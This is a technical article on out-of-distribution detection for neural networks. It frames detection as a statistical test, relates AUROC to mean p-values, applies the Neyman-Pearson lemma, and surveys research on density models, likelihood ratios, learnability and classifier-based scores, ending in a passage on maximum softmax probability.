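# Choosing the test statistic for out-of-distribution detection in neural networks

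## Out-of-distribution detection as a statistical test

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether a single input to a trained neural network comes from the distribution that produced the training data. Inputs that do are in-distribution (ID), and all others are OOD. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) gives a medical example in which a model trained to recognise certain skin lesions may, in a clinic, receive a picture of another skin condition or of healthy skin. How hard an OOD input is to detect depends on how closely it resembles the training classes. CIFAR-10, for example, is a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as airplanes, birds and trucks. For a classifier trained on it, the benchmark *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) counts photographs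 of other objects as near-OOD, and handwritten digits, textures and scenes as far-OOD.

### What a network outputs

A classifier turns its input into a long vector of numbers, the features, and its last layer turns the features into one number per class, the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

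Softmax probabilities are positive and add up to one for every input. With ten classes, the largest is at least one tenth, and no output represents "none of these". The closest substitute is an even spread over all the classes. This requires nearly equal logits, which ordinary training does nothing to produce on unfamiliar inputs. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) points out that supervised training minimises classification error on in-distribution data and does not optimise the network to judge whether an input belongs to that data.

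The network still makes a prediction when an input is out-of-distribution, often with high confidence. *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2017) cites classifiers of handwritten digits that assigned 91% probability to a digit when the input was random noise. In *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2026), an object detector with no giraffe class labelled a giraffe as a horse with confidence 0.96.

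Generative models, which learn the distribution of the inputs, output a log-likelihood $\log p(x)$ instead. Jaziri and colleagues note that this score is sensitive to low-level image statistics and can therefore rank OOD inputs wrongly, even though it seems to measure familiarity directly.

Whatever the raw material, most detectors compress it into a score, a single number per input. Here a higher score always means more OOD-like. The simplest common score is the maximum softmax probability, the probability of the predicted class, with its sign reversed. (Many papers orient their scores the other way, so their inequalities run in the opposite direction.)

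### Testing a single input

Gao, He and colleagues (2025), in *TSRE*, write the decision as a hypothesis test with a sample of one. Let $P_0$ be the distribution of ID inputs. The null hypothesis is that the input $x$ comes from $P_0$, and the alternative is that it comes from somewhere else:

$$H_0: x \sim P_0 \qquad \text{against} \qquad H_1: x \sim Q, \quad Q \neq P_0$$

The alternative hypothesis is deliberately broad: $Q$ may be any distribution in a large family, because whoever builds the detector usually does not know which one will occur.

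A test needs a test statistic $T(x)$ and a rejection region, the set of values for which it declares the input OOD. In the plainest case the statistic is the score itself and the rejection region is everything at or above a threshold $t$. Two probabilities then describe the test:

$$\text{false alarm rate} = P(T \geq t \mid \text{ID}), \qquad \text{power} = P(T \geq t \mid \text{OOD})$$

The false-alarm rate at threshold $t$ depends only on the null distribution, the distribution of $T$ over ID inputs, which can be estimated from the scores of held-out ID inputs. If $t$ is set at the 95th percentile of those scores, roughly 5% of future ID inputs will raise a false alarm. *DSDE* (2024) also sets its threshold at a quantile of ID scores, because OOD samples are not available in this formulation.

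A p-value carries the same information without fixing a threshold in advance. It is the probability, under the null distribution, of a statistic at least as extreme as the observed one. If the null distribution is continuous, the p-values of ID inputs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so a rule that rejects whenever $p \leq 0.05$ has a false alarm rate of exactly 5% (Reehorst and Schniter, 2025, *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection*). The method of Lee, Park and Kang gave a real horse a p-value of 0.92 and the giraffe above a p-value of 0.002, which means that about two in a thousand comparable ID detections lie at least as far from the known classes as the giraffe does.

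A test with a low false alarm rate can still have low power. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) proves a bound on false alarms for a detector of shifts in tabular data, but states that the bound controls nothing else. Power depends on how well the statistic separates the two kinds of data. For example, if $T$ is a random number independent of the input and the threshold is its 95th percentile, the test has a false alarm rate of 5%, but its power is also 5% against every $Q$.

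### Score, probability calibration and test

Designing a detector involves choosing a score and a test, and papers often conflate the two choices. The score is the quantity computed from the features, logits or likelihood. The test specifies which values of the score lead to rejection, against which null distribution and at which threshold. Two detectors can share a score but use different tests, for instance if one rejects only high values and the other rejects both very high and very low values.

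The remaining choice, probability calibration, concerns whether the network's probabilities are accurate as probabilities. *Credal Ensemble Distillation for Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) gives the usual gloss: predictions made with 80% confidence should be correct about 80% of the time. The standard measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $n$ test predictions by confidence into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence:

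$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \left| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \right|$$

Researchers compute expected calibration error (ECE) on in-distribution (ID) data, where predictions can be correct or incorrect. A network trained to recognize horses but not giraffes can therefore have an ECE of zero and still be as confident on giraffes as on horses. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) reports that, with CIFAR-100 as ID data and TinyImageNet as out-of-distribution (OOD) data, penalizing miscalibration during training improved ID calibration but did not help detection.

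The word "calibration" adds to the confusion because it also commonly refers to setting a detector's threshold. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) says that ID data are enough to "calibrate the detector", meaning to choose a tolerable false alarm rate and find the matching threshold. The "calibration samples" in *When to Trust a PFN* serve the same purpose. Neither procedure affects the accuracy of the class probabilities. Lee, Lee and colleagues use the term in a third sense in their title, where "confidence-calibrated" classifiers are trained towards an even spread of class probabilities on OOD inputs. ECE does not measure this property. From here on, "probability calibration" means the agreement between confidence and accuracy, and "reference set" means the ID data used to set a threshold.

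### AUROC and FPR95

Benchmarks seldom fix one threshold. Their main metric is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots power against the false alarm rate as the threshold varies. AUROC equals the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input. *In or Out?* (2023) notes that ties count as one half. AUROC is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for random guessing.

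Suppose four ID inputs have scores 1, 2, 3 and 4, and two OOD inputs have scores 2.5 and 5. They form eight pairs, each with one OOD and one ID input. The score 2.5 is higher than two of the ID scores, and 5 is higher than all four. The OOD input therefore has the higher score in six of the eight pairs, so the AUROC is 6/8, or 0.75.

The companion metric, FPR95, is the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, and its meaning depends on which class is "positive". *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced the ODIN detector, counts ID inputs as positive. A true positive is then an accepted ID input, a false positive is an accepted OOD input, and the threshold is the one that accepts 95% of ID inputs. In the language of testing this is a 5% false alarm rate, and so

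$$\text{FPR95} = 1 - \text{power at a 5\% false alarm rate}$$

An FPR95 of 30% means the test detects 70% of OOD inputs. Some papers report the complement, the true negative rate at 95% true positive rate, which is the test's power. Lee, Lee and colleagues raised that rate from 14.0% to 39.1% for a CIFAR-10 classifier with scene photographs as OOD data.

Other work counts OOD inputs as positive. In *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning, FPR95 is the share of normal inputs flagged as anomalies when the threshold is set to detect 95% of anomalies. Zhang and colleagues also define OOD as the positive class. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) criticizes studies for citing one another while switching between the two versions without explanation.

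Humblot-Renaux and colleagues simulated the scores of several hypothetical detectors, three of which have the same AUROC. All figures in the table are percentages, and the power column is calculated by subtraction.

| Simulated detector | AUROC | FPR95, ID positive | Power at 5% false alarms | FPR95, OOD positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 7 | 84.68 | 46.46 | 53.54 | 60.80 |
| Model 8 | 84.68 | 80.14 | 19.86 | 46.34 |
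| Model 9 | 84.68 | 53.70 | 46.30 | 62.61 |

Model 8 ranks first of the three under one convention and last by a wide margin under the other. From here on, FPR95 means the version with ID as positive. This version is more practical because its threshold comes from ID data alone and stays the same for every OOD dataset. The other version sets its threshold using OOD data, which a deployed detector does not have.

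### What rescaling a score can and cannot do

Replacing every score $s$ with $g(s)$, where $g$ is a strictly increasing function, does not change AUROC. Since $g(a) > g(b)$ exactly when $a > b$, every comparison between an OOD and an ID input has the same result. Squaring the scores in the small example gives 1, 4, 9 and 16 for the ID inputs and 6.25 and 25 for the OOD inputs, and the OOD input still has the higher score in 6 of the 8 pairs.

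Squaring the scores also leaves the test unchanged if the threshold is squared too. A threshold of 4.5 on the original scores catches one of the two OOD inputs with no false alarms, and a threshold of 20.25 on the squared scores gives the same result. If the scores are squared but the threshold stays at 4.5, the detector catches both OOD inputs but also flags two of the four ID inputs. This change comes from effectively lowering the threshold, since a threshold of about 2.12 on the original scores would have the same effect.

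*VERDICT* (2026), on a system that extracts data fields and attaches a confidence to each, contains a real instance. Its developers fitted one scaling parameter, a temperature, on 100 labelled fields from the new domain. ECE fell in all eight out-of-distribution settings, by between 0.004 and 0.159. The ranking of fields did not move, and a check found exact invariance in 399 of 400 cells. The paper is candid about the gain: anyone with those 100 labels could have re-tuned the decision threshold and reached the same operating point. (The argument needs a transformation of one number per item. A temperature that divides a whole vector of logits before the softmax is a different case, because it can reorder inputs.)

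A change to a detector can therefore improve its ranking only if it reorders inputs or breaks ties between them. Otherwise, it can only move the threshold. Lee, Park and Kang give an example of reordering in which half of an object detector's boxes are small and half are large. ID scores have mean 10 on small boxes and 0 on large ones, OOD scores have means 12 and 2, and every distribution is Gaussian with unit variance. An OOD box scores higher than an ID box of the same size with probability 0.92. When the sizes differ, the small box nearly always scores higher, whichever one is OOD. The AUROC over all boxes is the average of 0.92, 0.92, 1 and 0, or 0.71. Ranking each box only against ID boxes of its own size raises the AUROC to 0.92. This applies a different increasing transformation to each size, so a large box with score 3 can rank above a small box with score 10.

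Humblot-Renaux and colleagues consider it a defect that AUROC ignores the scale of the scores. Two of their simulated detectors reach 100% AUROC, one with a wide gap between ID and OOD scores and the other with hardly any. They would rather deploy the first because a slightly misplaced threshold affects it less. Their alternative metric, the area under the threshold curve (lower is better), gives the two detectors 5.17% and 42.72%. The worry about thresholds is sound, but the size of the gap is a poor measure of the risk. A steep S-shaped rescaling centred on the boundary would push the second figure close to zero without changing any decision, and the paper lists this sensitivity to transformations as a limitation. When the threshold is set at a quantile of the reference scores, their scale no longer matters, and any error in the threshold is an error in the share of ID inputs that fall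 beyond it.

### AUROC as a mean p-value

The p-value ties AUROC to the test directly. Take an OOD input with score $T_1$. Its p-value is the probability that an independent ID score $T_0$ is at least as large. Averaging over OOD inputs gives, for continuous scores,

$$E[p \mid \text{OOD}] = P(T_0 \geq T_1) = 1 - P(T_1 > T_0) = 1 - \text{AUROC}$$

In the small example, with the four ID scores as the whole null distribution, the OOD score 2.5 has p-value 2/4, because two ID scores reach it, and 5 has p-value 0. The mean is 0.25 and the AUROC is 0.75. (Where scores tie, the p-value must count a tie as one half for the identity to hold.)

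Statisticians knew this quantity long before anyone applied it to neural networks. Vexler (2020), in *Valid p-Values and Expectations of p-Values Revisited*, traces the expected p-value under the alternative to work by Dempster and Schatzoff in 1965, and derives a second form of it. The share of OOD inputs with $p \leq \alpha$ is by definition the power at false alarm rate $\alpha$, so

$$\text{AUROC} = \int_0^1 \text{power}(\alpha) \, d\alpha$$

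AUROC is the equally weighted average of the test's power over all false alarm rates from 0 to 1. In the small example, the power is 0.5 for false alarm rates below 0.5 and 1 from there on, which again averages to 0.75. Half of the weight falls on false alarm rates above 50%, where hardly anyone would run a detector, and only a twentieth falls on rates of 5% or less. Model 8 in the table can therefore match the AUROC of the two models it is compared with while detecting fewer than half as many OOD inputs as they do at a 5% false alarm rate.

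## Why no single test is best against every kind of unfamiliar input

AUROC averages a test's power, the share of OOD inputs it catches, over all false alarm rates, so we want the statistic with the most power at a given false alarm rate. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson found this statistic in 1933 for the case where OOD inputs come from one known distribution. The statistic depends on that distribution, which the designer of a detector usually does not know.

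### The Neyman–Pearson lemma

Suppose ID inputs have density $p_{in}$ and OOD inputs have density $p_{out}$. The likelihood ratio of an input is

$$LR(x) = \frac{p_{out}(x)}{p_{in}(x)}$$

By the lemma, if a test rejects when $LR(x) \geq t$, with $t$ set so that the false alarm rate is exactly $\alpha$, then no other test with a false alarm rate of $\alpha$ or less has higher power.

Adding a small patch of inputs to the rejection region increases false alarms in proportion to $p_{in}$ and detections in proportion to $p_{out}$. For a fixed false alarm rate, the best test therefore rejects the patches that add the most detections per false alarm, which are those with the highest likelihood ratio $p_{out}/p_{in}$.

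The proof takes a few lines. Let $R^*$ be the rejection region of the likelihood ratio test, and let $R$ be any other region with a false alarm rate $P_{in}(R) \leq \alpha$. The quantity $p_{out}(x) - t\,p_{in}(x)$ is positive or zero everywhere in $R^*$ and negative everywhere outside it. Its integral over $R^*$ is therefore at least as large as its integral over $R$:

$$\int_{R^*} (p_{out} - t\,p_{in})\,dx \;\geq\; \int_{R} (p_{out} - t\,p_{in})\,dx$$

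The integral of $p_{out}$ over a region is the power of the test that rejects there, and the integral of $p_{in}$ is its false alarm rate. Rearranging gives

$$\text{power}(R^*) - \text{power}(R) \;\geq\; t\,\big(\alpha - P_{in}(R)\big) \;\geq\; 0$$

(If the likelihood ratio takes some value with positive probability, hitting $\alpha$ exactly may require a random decision for inputs at the threshold.)

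The threshold $t$ changes with $\alpha$, but the ranking of inputs does not. One score therefore has the highest power at every false alarm rate at once, and so also the highest AUROC and the lowest FPR95. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, add that a Bayesian reaches the same ranking. If a share $\pi$ of all inputs is OOD, then

$$P(\text{OOD} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{1-\pi}{\pi \, LR(x)}}$$

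This probability rises with the likelihood ratio whatever $\pi$ is.

### Three tests against three alternatives

A one-dimensional example shows how much a test's power depends on $p_{out}$. Let ID inputs follow $N(0,1)$, and take three tests, each with a 5% false alarm rate. One rejects large $x$, another rejects $x$ far from zero in either direction, and the last rejects $x$ very close to zero. The table gives the power of each test against three choices of $p_{out}$.

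| Rejection region | $N(3,1)$ | $N(0)$, sd 3 | $N(0)$, sd 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x \geq 1.645$ | 0.91 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| $\lvert x \rvert \geq 1.960$ | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| $\lvert x \rvert \leq 0.063$ | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.47 |

Each test is the likelihood ratio test for the alternative in one of the columns. For the shifted alternative, the ratio is $e^{3x - 4.5}$, which increases with $x$. For the wide alternative it is $\frac{1}{3}e^{4x^2/9}$, which increases with $|x|$, and for the narrow one it is $10\,e^{-49.5x^2}$, which decreases with $|x|$. By the lemma, the largest number in each column is the highest detection rate possible for any test with 5% false alarms, which is 47% for the narrow alternative.

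Rejecting large $|x|$ is the test most people would write down first, because it rejects the inputs with the lowest ID density. It is the best test against the wide alternative and nearly as good as the best test against the shift, but it detects practically nothing from the narrow alternative, whose inputs sit at the peak of the ID density. Against that alternative, using $|x|$ as the score gives an AUROC of 0.06, far worse than guessing.

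A designer who considers all three alternatives equally plausible can average the three likelihood ratios and threshold the average. This test rejects $x$ above 2.15, below −2.75 and within 0.04 of zero, and its powers against the three alternatives are 0.80, 0.43 and 0.30. Its mean power of 0.51 is higher than that of any test in the table, but against each alternative it is less powerful than the test designed for that alternative.

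Hedging of this kind still requires a list of alternatives. If we have no list, we can cut the ID distribution into twenty equally likely slices and treat each slice in turn as the OOD distribution. Any test's average power over the slices equals its false alarm rate, because the slices together make up the ID distribution. A test with a 5% false alarm rate that flags more than 5% of inputs from some slices must therefore flag less than 5% from others. These alternatives are odd because they consist of ordinary inputs, but nothing in the ID data rules them out. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, cite concurrent work that also concludes that no test beats chance against an unspecified outlier distribution.

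### The alternative behind each statistic

Few designers write down a $p_{out}$, but they still use one implicitly, according to Zhang and Wischik, who call it the OOD proxy. The simplest proxy is a constant, which Christopher Bishop proposed in 1994 to reflect the idea that OOD inputs could be anywhere. The likelihood ratio is then proportional to $1/p_{in}(x)$, so the best test for this proxy rejects inputs with low density under $p_{in}$.

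*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) shows that a perfect density model ranks inputs exactly as a perfect classifier would after learning to tell ID data from uniform noise. A fitted density model is therefore the right tool if OOD inputs resemble uniform noise. But a classifier can separate photographs from television static without learning what separates one kind of photograph from another.

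Entropy, a measure of how evenly a classifier spreads its probabilities, also has a proxy. If $H(x)$ is the entropy of the predicted class probabilities, Zhang and Wischik show that rejecting inputs with high entropy is the likelihood ratio test against

$$p_{out}(x) \propto e^{H(x)}\, p_{in}(x)$$

They say they know of no work on what this distribution looks like, but part of the answer follows from the formula. With $K$ classes, $e^{H}$ lies between 1 and $K$, so the implied OOD data are ID data with more weight on the inputs that are hard to classify. For a classifier of cats and dogs, that means more blurry or ambiguous images of cats and dogs, but hardly any airplanes.

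The same construction works for almost any score $s$. Multiplying $p_{in}$ by $e^{s}$ and normalising gives a distribution against which $s$ is optimal, so finding such a proxy for a method is no evidence in its favour. The framework is useful because it replaces the vague question of whether a score is sensible with the concrete question of whether its implied alternative resembles the inputs the network will receive.

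### Density depends on the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh attack density scoring from another side. An input is only one description of an object, and an engineer could describe the same object differently without losing information, for instance by switching from Cartesian to polar coordinates. Their principle is that, with unlimited data, such a switch should not change which objects count as anomalies. Density breaks the principle. If $z = f(x)$ is an invertible change of coordinates in one dimension, then

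$$p_Z(z) = \frac{p_X(x)}{|f'(x)|}$$

Density rises where $f$ squeezes points together and falls where it spreads them apart. (In higher dimensions the Jacobian determinant takes the place of $f'$.)

In the running example, let $f$ be the cumulative distribution function of $N(0,1)$. In the new coordinates, ID data are uniform between 0 and 1. The points $x = 0$ and $x = 3$, whose densities were 0.399 and 0.004, now both have density 1, so low density no longer distinguishes any point from the rest. The likelihood ratio against $N(3,1)$ stays the same. At $x = 3$ it is $0.399/0.00443 = 90$ before and $90/1 = 90$ after, because the change of coordinates divides both densities by the same $|f'(x)|$.

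Le Lan and Dinh prove that a change of coordinates can alter densities almost arbitrarily. For a strictly positive density and any continuous positive score bounded away from zero, some invertible map makes the density in the new coordinates equal to that score at every point. Even if the map must leave the overall distribution unchanged, in two or more dimensions there is one that swaps the densities of any two chosen points.

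They point out that cameras, colour processing and downsampling already transform images in ways nobody chose with anomaly detection in mind, so the problem can arise without anyone scrambling images to fool a density model. They concede that the trick does not carry over directly to discrete data, where probabilities replace densities, but they expect arbitrary choices of discretisation to cause similar trouble. The result also fits the account of proxies. Thresholding a density is a likelihood ratio test against the uniform distribution *in the current coordinates*. Data that are uniform in one set of coordinates may not be uniform in another, so the choice of representation determines the alternative being tested against.

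### The likelihood ratio in practice

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, brought the likelihood ratio into deep generative modelling. They started from a failure other groups had already reported. They trained PixelCNN++, a model that predicts an image pixel by pixel, on CIFAR-10 and tested it on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. The model assigned higher likelihood to the house numbers than to the CIFAR-10 test images, with an AUROC of 0.095.

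They concluded that the background dominates the likelihood. With the clothing pictures of Fashion-MNIST as ID data, an image's likelihood correlated at 0.85 with its share of black pixels, and the handwritten digits of MNIST are mostly black. If background $x_B$ and meaningful content $x_S$ are independent, then $p(x) = p(x_B)\,p(x_S)$, and dividing by the likelihood under a second model that captures only the background leaves the likelihood of the content. To get such a model, they trained the same architecture on copies of the ID data with randomly chosen pixels replaced, typically 10% to 20% of them. This noise destroys the objects in an image but keeps its overall statistics.

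The ratio raised AUROC from 0.095 to 0.931 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN and from 0.089 to 0.994 on Fashion-MNIST against MNIST. The gain was smaller on a harder test with short DNA sequences, where bacterial classes discovered before 2011 were the ID data and those discovered after 2016 were the OOD data. AUROC rose from 0.626 to 0.755 on this test, which still beat the 0.695 of an ensemble of twenty classifiers.

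The likelihood's AUROC of 0.095 means that it separated the two datasets well, but in the wrong direction. Reversing its sign would have given 0.905, which differs from the ratio's 0.931 by less than the ratio's reported error of 0.032. But a reversed likelihood would be useless against noise, just as the test for small $|x|$ is useless against the wide alternative. The ratio's guess about $p_{out}$ also benefited from stand-in OOD data, since Ren and colleagues tuned the background model on greyscale CIFAR-10 images.

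Other groups built the denominator differently. One used the length of the image file after compression, another used a model that sees only small patches, and a third trained a model on a broad collection of natural images. Zhang and Wischik show that all of these are likelihood ratios with different proxies, and object to presenting them as fixes for a broken method. These ratios did not become the dominant practical detectors of unfamiliar images. In experiments with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Bitterwolf and colleagues found that density-based methods and the binary classifiers equivalent to them did similarly poorly compared with methods that use class labels.

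In theory, a classifier that separates ID data from their noisy copies ranks inputs exactly as Ren's ratio does, but this equivalence holds only for perfect estimates. When Ren and colleagues trained such a classifier on Fashion-MNIST, its AUROC against MNIST was 0.455, compared with 0.994 for the ratio. MNIST resembles neither Fashion-MNIST nor its noisy copies, and a finite network's output on such inputs depends on how it learned, which the lemma does not cover.

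### Methods trained on stand-in OOD data

The most direct way to supply a $p_{out}$ is to collect images that stand in for OOD inputs. Several popular methods train a classifier on labelled ID data together with a large stand-in set of unrelated images, in the hope that it generalises to other OOD inputs. Bitterwolf and colleagues worked out which score each method would compute if training succeeded perfectly. All of these scores can be computed from the probability $q(x)$ that the input is ID rather than from the stand-in set, and the largest class probability $m(x)$ given that it is ID. In the table, higher values mean more ID-like, so a detector reverses the sign.

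| Method | Score after perfect training |
|---|---|
| Extra "background" class, scored by that class's probability | $q$ |
| Energy-based training (a penalty on the scale of the logits) | equivalent to $q$ |
| Extra "background" class, scored by the largest ID class probability | $q\,m$ |
| Outlier Exposure (training towards even class probabilities on the stand-in set) | $q\,(m - \frac{1}{K}) + \frac{1}{K}$ |

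Since $q$ is a decreasing function of the likelihood ratio, it is the best score if the test inputs come from the stand-in distribution. The other scores also depend on the classifier's certainty, $m$, and can rank inputs differently. For example, with ten classes, an ID-looking image whose class is ambiguous might have $q = 0.9$ and $m = 0.5$, while a less ID-looking image has $q = 0.6$ and $m = 0.99$. The second image is more suspicious by $q$, but Outlier Exposure scores the two images 0.46 and 0.63, which makes the first more suspicious.

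This is a flaw only if the stand-in set is accurate. When it is not, the factor $m$ makes the score depend less on it, which may well be worth slightly worse performance when the set is accurate. Bitterwolf and colleagues report that the methods perform similarly when trained identically, so the choice between these formulas seems to matter less than the choice of stand-in data.

### What an algorithm can learn from ID data alone

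*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), a journal extension of their 2022 conference paper, treats the problem more abstractly. An algorithm sees only labelled ID samples and must choose a rule from a fixed set. In the paper's definition, detection is learnable over a collection of ID–OOD pairs if, as the sample grows, the algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest that any rule in the set could achieve, at a rate that holds for every pair in the collection. The paper also studies a version with AUROC in place of error.

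If the collection contains all pairs of ID and OOD distributions, detection is not learnable for any set of rules that offers a real choice. This is because the two distributions can overlap. Where they do, the best decision depends on the OOD distribution and on how common OOD inputs are, and ID samples carry no information about either.

Even without overlap, detection is unlearnable if the set of rules has finite VC dimension, the rules can accept arbitrarily many inputs as ID, and, for any given input, some rule in the set can flag it. VC dimension measures how flexible a set of rules is, and ordinary neural networks have a finite one. In normal supervised learning, by contrast, finite VC dimension guarantees learnability. For fully connected networks without overlap, detection is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but the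 number of possible images of CIFAR-10 size has about 7,400 digits, so the result offers little practical reassurance.

The more informative result covers a finite number of ID distributions, as when someone has a few datasets. For bounded inputs in this setting, detection is learnable in terms of error if and only if a "compatibility" condition holds. This condition requires that, for each ID distribution, a single rule be nearly optimal both at accepting ID inputs and at rejecting inputs from every OOD distribution that might accompany it. No such rule exists for the three alternatives in the earlier example. Fang and colleagues conclude that people should design different algorithms for different scenarios rather than expect one to work everywhere.

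Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) qualify part of this account in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. They distinguish uniform learnability, where one sample size suffices for every pair of distributions, from non-uniform learnability, where the required size is always finite but may depend on the pair. In their table of results, a distribution's support is the region where its inputs occur.

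| Assumption (two or more dimensions) | Non-uniformly learnable | Uniformly learnable |
|---|---|---|
| Supports do not overlap | No | No |
| Supports lie more than a known distance $\tau$ apart | Yes | If the ID support has a known maximum size |
| No overlap, and the ID or the OOD density is smooth to a known degree | Yes | If the ID support has a known maximum size |
| No overlap, and the ID support is convex | No | No |
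| No overlap, convex ID support, and ID inputs have a density | Yes | No |

The negative result in the first row is stronger than Fang and colleagues' result because it holds for every set of rules. Its proof also disproves a conjecture from their 2022 paper. Garov and Chaudhuri also show that if a share $a$ of test inputs is OOD, no algorithm has an expected error below $a(1-a)$ for all non-overlapping pairs. With 10% OOD inputs, that bound is 9%, compared with an error of 10% from accepting every input.

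The second row comes with a simple algorithm that rejects any input whose distance to the nearest training point exceeds $\tau$. This works because the assumption guarantees that no OOD input lies within $\tau$ of a training point, while with enough samples nearly all ID inputs do. The algorithm depends on knowing $\tau$, which is a property of the OOD data and cannot be determined from ID samples.

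These theorems concern the worst pair in a collection, so they do not limit a given detector's power against a particular kind of input, such as images of house numbers. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may succeed because real distributions and benchmarks have convenient properties. That is plausible, but if it is true, a good benchmark result transfers only to OOD inputs with the same properties.

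### Do classifiers answer the wrong question?

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) criticize the most common detectors, which use the features or logits of an ordinary classifier. They argue that distance in feature space measures whether an input has unusual features, and uncertainty in the logits measures whether its label is ambiguous, but neither is the same as coming from another distribution. For example, a network that has only learned to tell cats from dogs may confidently label an airplane as one of them if the airplane happens to have a feature that separates the two.

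Li and colleagues demonstrated the problem with features by training a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showing it dogs. Training did not require the network to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat, and the features of the two animals overlapped heavily. The Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features lie from the nearest class average, reached an AUROC of 0.537.

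At larger scale, they took four networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, and three OOD datasets. For each pair of network and dataset, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier given both ID and OOD features, which no real detector has. Even the oracle could not fully separate the harder datasets from the ID data. With DINOv2, a very large model pretrained on internet-scale data, the oracle's AUROC was still more than 5 points below perfect on ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from unseen classes.

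They call this shortfall irreducible for any feature-based method, but that is too strong, because a linear classifier finds the likelihood ratio only if the log-ratio is linear in the features. In the one-dimensional example, a linear score has an AUROC of 0.5 against the wide alternative, while $|x|$ has 0.80. The oracle is therefore a reasonable proxy for the best detector, but its AUROC is not an upper bound on what other detectors can achieve.

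Their experiment on feature selection is harder to dispute. They reduced the features to a few principal components, choosing the number that worked best for a given OOD dataset, and the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 points on average. However, the components that helped on ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and on photographs of plants and animals. As in the nine-power table, but now with real images, each alternative has its own best statistic, and finding it requires OOD data.

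Logit-based scores can be wrong about both familiar and unfamiliar images. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so a good classifier should be uncertain about them. When Li and colleagues compared only these photographs with ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC of the uncertainty scores was around 0.6. The networks were also as confident about pictures of striped textures as about ID images. Across 14 models, the average FPR95 of the logit-based scores exceeded 60%.

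Popular remedies do not fix the mismatch. Li and colleagues gave a classifier of keyboards and porcupines an extra class containing cups and skyscrapers. It then detected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but missed hamsters and mice. Outlier Exposure improved detection on most of their benchmarks with unseen classes, but it lowered accuracy by more than 10% on corrupted or restyled images of the known classes. A more accurate density model can also make detection worse. If ID data follow $N(0,1)$ and OOD data follow $N(2,1)$, the exact ID density gives an AUROC of 0.86, while a model whose mean is far too low gives 0.92 because it happens to rank inputs by $x$.

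Li and colleagues point out that epistemic uncertainty, the part of a model's uncertainty that comes from limited data, shrinks as ID data accumulate, while OOD inputs do not become any rarer. In a three-class experiment with a Bayesian last layer, detection based on this uncertainty got worse as the training set grew.

Researchers often use OOD benchmarks to judge estimates of epistemic uncertainty. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) points out that, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, these benchmarks reward $p_{out}(x)/p_{in}(x)$, which does not depend on the labels or on how wrong the model is. Standard epistemic measures instead estimate the regret, which is the model's expected loss on an input minus that of the best possible predictor.

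To measure regret, Paplhám and colleagues used CIFAR-10H, which has about fifty human labels for each CIFAR-10 test image. They ranked fourteen uncertainty methods by how well they identified regret and by how well they detected OOD inputs. The rank correlation between the two orders was only 0.18 for near-OOD data and 0.04 for far-OOD data. Noise is unlikely to explain this, since the regret rankings from two training runs had a correlation of 0.93. On a set of face photographs with many age estimates per face, the correlations between regret and OOD rankings were higher, at 0.64 and 0.47. Winning an OOD benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a method estimates epistemic uncertainty well, and a method that estimates it poorly may still be a good OOD detector.

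The best reply to Li and colleagues is that the mismatch is real but not specific to classifiers. Every statistic built from ID data alone relies on a guess about $p_{out}$, and their own results on density models show that this remains true without a classifier. The optimal score also depends on the purpose of detection. Paplhám and colleagues note that it changes when a system must both classify ID inputs and reject OOD ones. A user who mainly wants to avoid wrong predictions may prefer to accept an unfamiliar input that the classifier handles correctly.

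In one of the failures that Li and colleagues report, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another had an FPR95 of over 95% on SNLI, a different dataset. But SNLI poses the same task with the same three labels, so a detector that rejected it all could throw away many correct answers. This objection doesn't apply to the dog among the cats, where every label the network can give is wrong.

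## Scores computed from logits, probabilities and features

The most common scores are short formulas applied to a classifier's feature vector $h$, its logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ or its softmax probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_K$. Each step from features to logits to probabilities can lose information that a score using only the probabilities cannot recover.

### Scores from the class probabilities

The score based on the maximum softmax probability (MSP) is

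$$s_{\text{MSP}} = -\max_k p_k$$

MSP ignores how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. It should work when OOD inputs fall between the known classes, so that no class gets most of the probability. It fails when an OOD input has the features of one class, as with the giraffe that the object detector classified as a horse.

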